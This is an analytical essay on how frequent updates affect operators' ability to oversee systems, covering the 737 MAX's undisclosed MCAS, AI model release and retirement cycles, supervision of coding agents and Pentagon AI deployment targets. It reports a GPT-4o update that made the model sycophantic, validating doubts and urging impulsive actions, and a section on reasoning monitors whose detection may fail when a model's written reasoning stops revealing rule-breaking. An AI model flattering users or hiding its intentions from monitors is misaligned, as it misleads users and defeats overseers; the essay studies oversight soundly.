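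An airline pilot needs a type rating, which is permission to fly one type of aircraft. When a manufacturer releases a new variant of that type, pilots who know the old one take differences training, which covers only how the two differ. In the United States, the manufacturer proposes how much training they need. A Flight Standardization Board at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then evaluates the variant and sets the minimum level.

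The levels run from A to E. At level A, pilots read a handout or bulletin. At level B, they take a class or a computer course. Levels C and D add practice on training devices, and level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

Airlines prefer the lower levels because simulator sessions cost money and take crews away from scheduled flights. A manufacturer can more easily sell a new variant if an airline's existing pilots can fly it after a short course. According to the US House transportation committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The board set level B for pilots moving from the previous 737.

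### The function left out of the manual

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they sat further forward. In some manoeuvres near a stall, the control column would have been easier to pull back than the rules allowed. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilot corrected the tail with the trim switches, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

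Pilots read nothing about this in their manual or course. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out, on the ground that crews would meet it only far outside normal flight. But Boeing also extended the function to lower speeds and raised the maximum tail movement in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about that extension. (A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.)

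A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly set off MCAS.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a failure, correct it with the trim switches and, if it continued, follow the standard 737 procedure of cutting power to the motor that moves the tail. The House committee reports that Boeing assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

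The US National Transportation Safety Board examined these assumptions in September 2019. It found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail's movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. In the real events, the control column also shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Three crews faced this failure, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. One of them, on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, eventually cut the power to the motor with help from a third pilot in the cockpit and landed safely.

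A paragraph about MCAS in the manual might not have been enough. Indonesian investigators listed the missing guidance among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. Afterwards Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, could not move the tail by hand at high speed and apparently switched the power back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The American safety board agreed with Ethiopian investigators that MCAS played a central part, but complained that their report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

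The MAX case concerns one undisclosed change, so it cannot show what many frequent changes would do to pilots. The MAX was a new variant, not an update to an aircraft in service, although MCAS was a hidden change in a familiar machine for pilots trained on the older 737. The design of MCAS was also dangerous in itself. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required not only simulator training but also new software that compared both sensors and acted only once in each event.

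### Trained crews and ordinary drivers

Before a changed airliner enters service, someone must assess what its pilots need to learn. Drivers have no equivalent safeguard, although governments do place some limits on vehicle updates. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much the airline safeguard depends on the manufacturer's description of the change. The FAA board misunderstood the scope of one function, so it could not set suitable training for it. Airlines then took the training level the board chose as assurance that a short course was enough.

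Accident counts are weak evidence of how well pilots and drivers keep up with updates, so the MAX does not show that drivers manage just as well without training. Airlines select their pilots and test them regularly in simulators, and two pilots share a cockpit. Investigators examine a fatal airliner crash for months or years, whereas manufacturers never learn of many car crashes. NHTSA notes that Tesla mostly receives crash data when an airbag or similar device has fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

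Drivers can also avoid automation they distrust more easily than the MAX pilots could. A driver who distrusts a new release can leave Autopilot off, as some FSD users did. The MAX pilots could not choose to avoid MCAS because they did not know it existed, and flying by hand did not help because MCAS worked only during manual flight.

Cars are updated often and airliners less so, and the two also differ in regulation and training. A regulator that examines each change before release also slows the changes down. The redesigned MAX software, for example, took 20 months to reach passengers after the grounding. Pilots get fewer changes and more training than drivers, who have no compulsory training. Even if pilots turned out to understand their systems much better, we could not tell from this comparison whether the training or the slower pace was responsible.

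## Can users keep up with new versions of AI assistants and agents?

Like Tesla drivers, people who use an AI assistant at work may find that its behaviour has changed overnight. Some now supervise agents, AI systems that use tools to take actions such as editing files or running commands. A user may discover an agent's new weakness only after the agent has acted.

### How often the model changes

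Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one capability score for each AI model and tracks which model scores highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. Epoch counts any rise in the top score as a change of lead, even one within the margin of error.

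The time a model stays in the lead differs from the time between updates for any particular user. Someone who works only with Anthropic's Claude has nothing to relearn when OpenAI takes the lead, and an assistant can change several times while the same model stays on top. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list at least six changes to Instant, ChatGPT's fast everyday model, in the 18 weeks from 22 January to 28 May 2026. Two were new versions, and the other four adjusted the style or tone of an existing version without renaming it. The last of these four also removed canvas, a workspace for longer documents.

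A change of tone can affect oversight. OpenAI promoted GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, as more accurate and less given to unnecessary caveats. A user who had learned to double-check any answer that came with a caveat would check fewer answers after the update, and some of the unchecked ones would be wrong. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happened. The release notes describe what OpenAI wanted to improve but give no compatibility score, so users cannot use them to identify which previously correct answers might now be wrong. Mohanty and colleagues point out that developers cannot practically test a model for every kind of work, because people use it in ways the developers did not foresee.

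### Fixed versions and forced moves

When OpenAI retires a model from ChatGPT, existing conversations continue on a newer one. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 12 June 2026 and moved its conversations to GPT-5.5, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists GPT-5.5's own retirement from ChatGPT on 14 October. A project begun in December was therefore on its second model by summer and needed a third by autumn. Custom GPTs, which are assistants with saved instructions, also move automatically, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. They keep the instructions that their authors wrote for a different model.

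ChatGPT can also switch models without any update. Since GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, ChatGPT has been able to choose between a quick answer and slower reasoning for each request. In March 2026 OpenAI made a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The smaller model was not in the menu, so users could not select it to learn its weaknesses.

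Companies that build their own software on these models can avoid most of this by pinning a version, which means requesting an exact model, often by a name that includes a date. They keep getting that model until the developer retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised ones, but sometimes only two weeks' for previews. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for public models.

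| Model | Released | Retirement notice | Shutdown date | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |

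*Availability to software developers. OpenAI retired o3 and GPT-5 from ChatGPT earlier.*

A pinned model can stay the same for a year or more, about as long as some hospital measures took to recover from a new record system, but the eventual change may be larger. A company that kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the last day and moved to the recommended Sonnet 5.5 skipped two versions, so its staff had one change to learn instead of three, though nobody has measured which is easier.

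Users who get six months' notice of a model's retirement may also have less time than that to test its replacement. OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement in June 2026, and by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. That model came out on 29 September, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long developers support their software. Users therefore had about ten weeks to test it before the shutdown. By then GPT-6.2 Sol was also out.

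Software that requests a retired Claude model gets an error message. This can stop work, but nobody will mistake it for normal operation. ChatGPT avoids the interruption by automatically replacing the old model with a different one, but users may not realise they have anything to relearn. This resembles the alarm button that an update replaced with another button in the same spot.

The person who supervises the assistant often has no say in which version it runs. Developers choose the pinned version, and OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets administrators keep some older models during a transition. OpenAI may also provide dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, which could suit large customers such as the Pentagon.

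### Who noticed the changes

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it too eager to please. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users noticed quickly, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of uncritical praise for almost any idea. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

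OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to good test scores and favourable user trials. According to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI had also given too much weight to immediate thumbs-up ratings during training. Users' approval of individual answers had therefore helped produce a model that many of them disliked. The software developer Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch a year earlier, so users could learn little from the name about which version they had.

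GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and several reasoning models as ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac. The older models disappeared from the menu, so the change was hard to miss. Within a day, many users were complaining that GPT-5 was colder or less capable, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give paying users GPT-4o back. He also said that the automatic switching between models had broken down for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was. Some users therefore blamed the new model for poor answers that the fault had caused. The complaints are good evidence that people had become attached to GPT-4o, which VentureBeat calls a "fan favorite", but they do not show whether anyone became worse at catching mistakes when GPT-5 replaced it.

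Anthropic had a less visible problem in the same month. In September 2025 it reported that three faults in the systems running its models had made some of Claude's answers worse. The first began on 5 August and initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Users reported poor answers, but Anthropic at first could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reveal the problem. Anthropic fixed the first fault on 4 September, a month after it began. Pinning a model version would not have protected customers, because the model itself had not changed.

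Developers' own monitoring sometimes catches problems quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model in less than a week, after automated monitoring detected that more of its answers were being flagged for their content. But in January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned on the "Extended" setting, and took 25 days to restore it. OpenAI does not say who noticed the error. Until it was fixed, users who chose "Extended" for difficult questions got less reasoning than before, although the setting's name had not changed.

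These cases are compatible with the experiment in which people could not tell when a face-recognition model had changed. That experiment measured how well each participant judged, whereas a developer with millions of users may need only a small share of them to notice and complain. Individual users can still be wrong, as those participants often were, so complaints are useful as a warning to the developer but unreliable as a guide for a single operator. The GPT-4o update also changed the tone of ordinary conversations. An update that made the model worse at one type of tax calculation would affect fewer people, and most of them would need to know the right answer to notice.

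### Learning to ask differently

To benefit fully from a better model, users may have to change their prompts, the written instructions they give it. Eaman Jahani and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,900 people to write prompts for an image generator to reproduce a target image as closely as they could. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that automatically rewrote their prompts, without telling them which.

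People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target image and wrote longer, more descriptive prompts. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, the researchers ran the prompts written for each model through the other model. About half of the improvement came from the better model and half from the different prompts. Automatic prompt rewriting removed more than half of DALL-E 3's advantage, probably because the added details moved the image away from the target.

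This suggests that people can adapt to a model without being told about it, at least when they can see how far they are from the goal after every attempt. However, each participant used only one model, so nobody had to unlearn habits from an earlier one. The experiment also measured how well people used the model, not how well they noticed its errors. A lawyer who asks an assistant to summarise a contract has nothing like the target image to compare the summary with.

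OpenAI recommends that customers run representative requests on both the old and the new model and compare the outputs before switching. A company that uses only its existing prompts for this comparison may underestimate how much the new model can do, and will miss any errors that appear once staff start writing prompts differently. It could repeat the comparison after a few weeks with the prompts that staff are then using.

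### Supervising an agent after an update

Someone who supervises a coding agent might write a specification, read the agent's plan, approve its commands and run tests on the finished program. Suppose the old model often failed to implement part of the specification, so the supervisor learned to list every requirement twice and check that nothing was missing. A new model implements everything but also adds features nobody requested. The repeated list is now unnecessary, and checking for missing parts will not reveal the additions. The program may pass every test and still contain code the supervisor has never read.

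A user on OpenAI's developer forum describes a similar change in a thread about the withdrawal of two older coding models. The user says those models followed specifications exactly, while GPT-5.4 and 5.5 added things and took shortcuts. The user accepts that people who start without a specification may prefer the new behaviour. This is one person's impression, but it shows how an improvement for some users can make others' way of working less reliable.

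Developers also revise what they want agents to do. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, that a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority if this fits what the user wants. A supervisor who assumed that only written instructions could direct the agent would have to revise that assumption. Other updates give supervisors more control. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, can present a plan at the start and let the user redirect it while it works.

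Anthropic published data in February 2026 on how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. New users automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something seems wrong.

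That would be a reasonable way to supervise, but the data don't measure how well it works. Nobody planted errors, so an interruption might have prevented a serious mistake or merely changed a detail. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start. At three sessions per working day, reaching 750 would take about a year, and the model would probably have changed several times by then. If automatic approval stays on after an update, the user is giving the new model freedom based on experience with an earlier one.

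In their study of writing assistants, Rismani and colleagues suggest that people's sense of control may depend more on what the software lets them do than on how well they understand it. Supervisors who approve each of an AI agent's commands may therefore feel in control even if they no longer know which commands to check more closely.

### When the monitoring tools change

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act. Overseers can read it, or have another program search it for signs that the model is about to break a rule. This works only if the written reasoning reveals what the model is going to do, and how well it does so can change from one version to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

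After such an update, fewer alerts might mean that the agent misbehaves less or that its reasoning no longer reveals its misbehaviour. To find out which, an organisation would have to give the new model tasks in which it is known to break rules and count how many violations the monitor catches. It would have to repeat the test for each new version, because a detection rate measured on one model may not apply to the next.

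Testing tools can change at the same time as the models they test. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had made its Evals dashboard, which customers used to test models, read-only and advised customers to move to another tool. It scheduled the dashboard to close on 30 November, 11 days before the shutdown of GPT-5 and o3. A customer who switched models and testing tools at once would have difficulty telling which had changed the scores. Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary, from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, so some developers would have had to change how they run repeated tests.

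### Do better models need less supervision?

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This offers some support for the argument that users don't need to keep up with a model that makes fewer mistakes. But people also intervene less when they fail to notice errors, and these figures don't show whether that contributed to the decline.

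The reply is correct under a condition that can be written down. If *e* is the share of tasks in which the agent makes an error and *c* the share of those errors that the supervisor catches, the share of tasks with an uncaught error is

*e × (1 − c)*

If the old version makes errors in 10% of tasks and the supervisor catches 80% of them, 2% of tasks end with an uncaught error. If the new version makes errors in 4% of tasks, she needs to catch only half of them to keep that rate the same. If it makes errors in 2% of tasks, she could stop checking without raising the rate.

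However, people tend to give a better agent more work. If the user assigns 300 tasks to the version with a 4% error rate in the time that the old one handled 100, it makes 12 errors. To keep the number of uncaught errors at two, she must catch ten of them, or 83%. That is a higher share than before, and she has less time per task and may not yet recognise the errors. The seriousness of the errors also matters, because one deleted database can do more harm than 50 spelling mistakes.

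To best test whether a new version needs supervisors who have kept up with it, researchers would plant realistic errors of the kind each version makes. Experienced users of the old version would supervise it on one set of tasks and the new version on another, first immediately after the update and again after some weeks of practice. The new version would also do the tasks alone. If it left no more serious errors uncorrected than the old version did with a supervisor, it would not need such supervisors for that kind of work. If supervisors caught far fewer errors just after the update than they did after practice, it would still need them. Developers could run this test during the notice period before the old version is retired, while both versions are still available.

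## How do military and commercial organisations decide how fast to update?

AI developers decide when to release a new model, but a large customer can often decide how soon its staff switch to it. The US military has chosen to switch quickly because its leaders fear losing to a force that adapts faster. Commercial software companies also update often and have developed ways to catch a bad release early. Neither group's main published targets include the time operators need to relearn a system.

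### An enemy that adapts within weeks

Supporters of fast military updates rely heavily on evidence from the war in Ukraine. *Compiling Advantage*, a memo by Lord and Patt for the Hudson Institute think tank, reports that a military radio there lasts about three months before Russian jamming forces its users to reprogram or replace it. A new weapon reaches its best performance about two weeks before countermeasures appear. The "efficiency" of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, fell from 70% to 6% in six weeks.

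The shell's effectiveness fell to 6% because the enemy had changed while the shell stayed the same. Neither an update nor a loss of skill among the gunners caused the fall. A fix would have been worth a good deal of relearning. If it had restored the shell's effectiveness to 70%, but gunners had managed only half of that while they got used to it, the resulting 35% would still have been nearly six times as high as 6%.

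Lord and Patt also report that Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers reach about 50% efficiency, while those that have to send feedback to a manufacturer and wait for changes struggle to reach 20%. The memo footnotes the Excalibur figures but not the drone figures, and it doesn't define efficiency. If efficiency means the share of drones that hit their targets, a unit with programmers uses about two drones per hit and the others use at least five. It could also mean the share that get through jamming, whether or not they hit anything.

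Units that can write software may also have more money or better pilots, so part of the gap may not come from updates. The units differ in who makes the updates as well as how fast they arrive. A pilot whose programmer works in the same unit can ask what changed and complain the same evening. An army that sent equally frequent updates from a distant office might get much worse results.

An update that counters a new jammer may also require operators to relearn little. A radio can use different frequencies after an update but keep the same buttons, so its operator can use it as before. Lord and Patt accept that some military software does not need constant updates. Their recommendation on training concerns the officials who buy software, and they do not explain how operators would keep up.

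### The 30-day target

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed an AI strategy for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) directs the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to arrange a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables" the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The CDAO must make this possible, but the memorandum does not oblige every unit to switch models by day 30. It also makes suppliers' ability to meet the schedule a primary criterion when the department buys models.

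The CDAO must also measure how fast seven priority projects deploy their software, and report the results every month. Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He sets up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law, and orders the department to eliminate "blockers to" a list of activities that includes test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth counts testing among the obstacles, although "blockers to" testing could literally mean whatever holds testing up.

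The unclassified text does not require anyone to train operators when a model changes. It does require each part of the department to submit a plan for hiring and developing AI talent, and each service and combatant command to appoint a leader to develop tactics alongside the technology. Either measure could lead to operator training.

The department's main AI platform for staff is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that employees can take free live or recorded training for each product on the platform. In his launch message, Hegseth told everyone to "log in, learn it" and use it in their work immediately. The department's chief data officer was less directive in April, saying that the department was not prescribing how people use the tools.

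New models have reached the platform more slowly than the strategy intended. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro became fully available there eight weeks after its commercial release, almost twice the 30-day target. Users had a preview for several weeks before that, so some may have had the model within 30 days. Eight weeks is still quick for the Pentagon, where a typical security approval takes 12 months, according to Lord and Patt, though they put the CDAO's own approval at six weeks.

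Adding new suppliers took longer. Hegseth promised xAI's Grok "later this month" in a January speech, according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced ChatGPT for the platform on 9 February. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT both went live on 31 August. A contract dispute kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and uses connected with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

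Staff can now ask three products the same question, and differences between the answers may reveal an error. But each product has its own weak spots, which change when its supplier updates it. If each supplier released a new model every two months, someone who used all three would get a new model about every 20 days.

GenAI.mil also lets users build agents by describing what they want in ordinary language. Nextgov reports that users had built more than 100,000 agents by April, and that building one takes little training. As with custom GPTs, a new model could at once change how thousands of these agents behave, including some whose builders have moved to another post.

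Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. Use is easy to count, and DefenseScoop (2026) reports that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users by June. But that count doesn't measure whether users catch the system's wrong answers.

### Fielding software before testers can assess it

Some advocates of faster updates also urge caution. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2026) welcome the Navy's ability to update a warship's combat software at sea, as it did in 2024, but warn that the Pentagon can field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it. They cite a 2024 Defense Science Board study that found this gap was widening.

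Military systems are hard to update quickly partly because they exchange data, so a change to one can disrupt another. Ten systems that all exchange data have 45 connections between them, and 20 have 190. Updating one of the 20 means testers have to recheck 19 connections. In a Navy project called Overmatch, developers delivered new software to ships over the air, but checking that it worked with other systems on a large scale was complex and slow.

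Late testing also affects operators' oversight, because crews can learn from test reports where a system fails. Suppose a full test takes eight weeks and a new version comes out every four. By the time the testers finish, developers will have released two newer versions, and the weaknesses in the report may have disappeared or moved.

Simulation and automated testing could shorten that delay, but Schmidt and Guertin consider many of the tools too immature. The Pentagon had to abandon its first attempt at a combat simulator for testing the F-35 fighter. The replacement worked well, but only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 of the aircraft.

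Schmidt and Guertin both used to direct the Pentagon's office of operational testing, which the department has since cut back sharply, so they have reason to defend its work. They describe individual failures, such as a drone that could not link with a Navy ship, but do not count how many rapid updates went wrong. Their argument that the risk is growing is plausible, but the size of the risk remains unknown. They also say that a force can now update user training, among other things, in hours, days or weeks. A force may be able to rewrite a lesson that quickly, but crews still need time to take it and practise.

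Ratanaphruks (2026), in *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, reports that contracts often leave out human-factors work, even though Pentagon policy requires programmes to consider it. This work includes interviewing users, testing prototypes with them and planning their training. When a contract omits it, companies that compete on price have little reason to include it in their bids. Ratanaphruks takes this finding from earlier publications and did not count contracts.

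Ratanaphruks also used public sources to score ten military software programmes on their attention to users. Programmes that the Pentagon bought through newer and faster routes tended to score higher, which contradicts the idea that speed necessarily leads to neglect of users. But part of this result comes from the scoring method, which counted the buying route towards the score. Newer programmes have also had less time to attract bad reports.

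One of the ten, an Army artillery system, scored well on outcomes despite having traditional contractors. Its developers had used soldiers' feedback in each development cycle. Like the Ukrainian drone figures, this suggests that close contact between developers and operators may matter as much as speed. But the outcome scores cover factors such as usability, adoption and training burden, and do not measure whether soldiers notice when the system is wrong.

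### How commercial developers catch a bad release

Commercial developers who practise continuous delivery run automated tests on every change before release. Many then give the new version to a small share of users and watch the usage data. They extend the release if nothing looks wrong and restore the old version if something does. This staged release limits how many people a fault can affect.

Staged release works best with many users. A company with two million users who each use the product once a day might start with 1% of them, or 20,000 people. A fault that affects one use in 1,000 would then appear about 20 times on the first day. An armed force with 200 consoles would, at the same 1%, start with two. If each console were used once a day, the same fault would take an average of 500 days to appear.

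Usage data can also mislead developers about oversight. Users may override an automated adviser less often because they have stopped noticing its errors. Reversing an update does not immediately restore users' old habits, because someone who has spent two weeks adapting to the new version has to relearn the old one.

The best-known research on continuous delivery comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google. DORA uses five measures of software delivery and reliability: how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to go live, how quickly the team recovers from a failed release, what share of releases need an urgent fix or reversal, and how much rework there is. DORA added the rework measure in 2024.

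An incompatible update could score perfectly on all of these measures. In the hypothetical case of the doctor and her elderly patients, the developer might deliver the new version on time, without a crash or an urgent fix. The release would count as a failure only if someone discovered the new errors and had to reverse or repair the update.

*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, who build software for others. The industry analyst firm RedMonk (2025) quotes the report's estimate that people who use more AI report being more effective themselves but having less stable software delivery. The survey did not test whether the people who receive the respondents' software understand it, so it cannot show that users stay proficient when releases are frequent.

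### Do commercial findings apply to military operators?

Military operators do very different jobs. Someone who drafts documents on GenAI.mil works much like a commercial user, while a missile crew does not.

| Factor | Commercial users | Office staff on GenAI.mil | Weapon crews in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | Often daily | Often daily | Routine tasks often, real engagements almost never |
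| Staff rotation | Irregular | Regular for uniformed staff | Regular |
| Training time | Little or none | Free courses | Compulsory courses and exercises |
| Feedback | Usually quick | Usually quick | Mostly from exercises |
| Freedom to defer an update | Some, especially for companies | Little | Little for the crew itself |
| Cost of error | Usually small | Usually small | Can be fatal |
| Adversary | Mainly fraudsters and hackers | Mainly hackers and spies | An enemy force |

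*Typical conditions. Individual jobs vary, and some commercial users, such as hospital staff, also face fatal errors.*

The difference between office staff and crews may shrink. According to ExecutiveGov, CDAO head Cameron Stanley is looking at bringing GenAI.mil to higher classification levels. Hegseth's strategy also includes AI agents for battle management, and his demand for rapid model updates covers all levels of the force. Experience with office software could therefore influence how fast the Pentagon updates combat software.

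Commercial users can recover quickly from a small update when they repeat the same tasks every day. GenAI.mil users and crews doing routine work should too, but crews may not recover as quickly on tasks they seldom perform, as the Vanderbilt nurses' errors after a computer failure suggest.

Military postings end on a schedule, so findings about staff who stay in one job only partly apply to military crews. If crew members stay for two years, none of them gets five years of practice on the software, even if it goes unchanged for that long. A slower update cycle may therefore help crews less than it would help a company's long-serving staff. Newcomers who arrive from a unit with a different version have old habits to unlearn, unlike those who have never used the system.

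Training time also limits the comparison. A company can release new software every week without running a course, since its customers mostly learn by using the product. Weapon crews learn much of their work in courses and exercises, which instructors have to revise after a significant change. DORA's measures do not cover these revisions, so a military school cannot use them to judge whether it could keep up with weekly releases. Office staff on GenAI.mil can learn by using the product, as commercial users do, and may also skip the training.

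Commercial methods that depend on quick feedback suit Ukraine's drone units better than they suit a peacetime missile crew. Drone pilots fly often and soon learn whether the drone reached its target. A missile crew may go years without seeing how its system behaves in a real attack. The drone units' wartime success with rapid updates may therefore not carry over to other military operators.

Some defence staff had no choice about when to switch tools, so evidence from customers who did choose does not apply to them. The CDAO scheduled the shutdown of GAMECHANGER, its search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, for 26 June 2026, when users were to get only a trial version of the replacement on GenAI.mil. The full version was due later in the summer. During the contract dispute, the Pentagon also ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems. Staff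 who relied on Claude in those systems had to change tools for reasons unrelated to the tools' quality.

Releasing updates and learning from their mistakes is a reasonable policy when the developer can reverse a bad release and users can correct the damage. This is true of most office work, although a wrong figure in a signed contract may be expensive. The policy is unsuitable for live weapons because nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong aircraft. A military force could still release new weapon software in stages if crews first used it only in simulators and exercises.

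The biggest difference is that military systems face an enemy who looks for their weaknesses and exploits them, whereas most commercial software handles cases that do not depend on its weaknesses. In the earlier worked example, the updated adviser was right in 90 of 100 cases but wrong in eight where the user trusted it. An enemy who learned what those eight had in common could create only cases of that kind, and the adviser's high average accuracy would no longer protect anyone. A quick update could correct the errors before the enemy had exploited them for long. But every update can introduce new errors, and the enemy may discover them before the crew does.

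## How often can a system change before its operators fall behind?

No study found so far has tested how often a system can be updated before its operators fall behind. The National Academies recommend user tests to show how easily people can anticipate and detect unexpected behaviour, but they set no limit on the number of updates.

Two studies examine update frequency, but neither measures operators' skill. *More Haste, Less Speed* examines how frequent updates to mobile apps affect consumers' interest. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) uses a computer simulation in which a population and an AI system learn about a changing world. Beyond a certain frequency, further AI updates hardly improve the population's understanding, so a developer could save money by making fewer. The paper does not study how updates disrupt users, leaving that to future work.

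### What the answer depends on

Any limit on how often a system can change depends on how long operators take to relearn it, which varies widely between jobs. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, fitted a model to data on twelve kinds of learning and found that activities involving more decisions tended to take longer to learn. One surgeon was still improving after hundreds of operations. Bansal and colleagues found that people learned an AI's error boundary more easily when it involved fewer features and the errors were not random. Hatherley argues that relearning may also take longer when users don't understand how an update has changed the system's reasoning.

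How often operators practise matters as much as how often the system changes. Jovanovic and Nyarko point out that a farmer trying a new method learns from one crop at a time, at most two or three times a year. An operator who meets an emergency procedure only in an annual drill has even fewer chances to learn. How people practise also matters. Many soldiers prefer to learn software by trying things out, but Goodwin reports that this is inefficient and ineffective.

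The limit also depends on how much of the operator's knowledge each update invalidates, and on whether the improvement is worth the relearning.

### A simple model of repeated relearning

This model is illustrative, and none of its numbers comes from a study. An operator's skill is a share of the most they could achieve on the current version. Practice closes the gap to that ceiling with a time constant of *τ* weeks, so 63% of the gap closes in *τ* weeks. An update arrives every *T* weeks and removes a share *d* of the operator's current skill.

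Between updates the gap shrinks by a factor *q* = *e*^(−*T*/*τ*). If skill just before an update is *S*, the update cuts it to (1 − *d*)*S*, and practice then brings it back up. Once the cycle repeats itself, skill returns to the same *S* each time:

*S = 1 − q[1 − (1 − d)S]*

which gives

*S = (1 − q) ÷ (1 − (1 − d)q)*

If each update removes 30% of operators' current skill and they relearn with a time constant of four weeks, their skill just before each update settles at 68% of its maximum when updates come every two weeks and at 98% when they come every twelve.

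The decline to 68% takes several updates. An operator who starts at the ceiling recovers to 82% two weeks after the first update, but reaches only 74% before the third update and 71% before the fourth. Researchers who followed her through only one update would record the 82% and miss the later decline.

The formula can also give the shortest interval between updates that meets a given standard. Suppose operators must regain 90% before the next update, and the time constant is 20 days of practice. Someone who practises five days a week completes 20 days of practice in four weeks, while someone who practises once a week takes 20 weeks.

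| Skill lost per update | Shortest interval, practice five days a week | Shortest interval, practice one day a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 2.6 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 30% | 5.2 weeks | 26 weeks |

*Illustrative figures from the model.*

A monthly release that removes 10% of operators' proficiency would therefore suit daily users but leave weekly users permanently below standard. A stricter organisation might also want 90% proficiency on the first morning after an update. If the update removes more than 10%, operators have to train on the new version before it goes live to meet that standard, however long the interval between updates.

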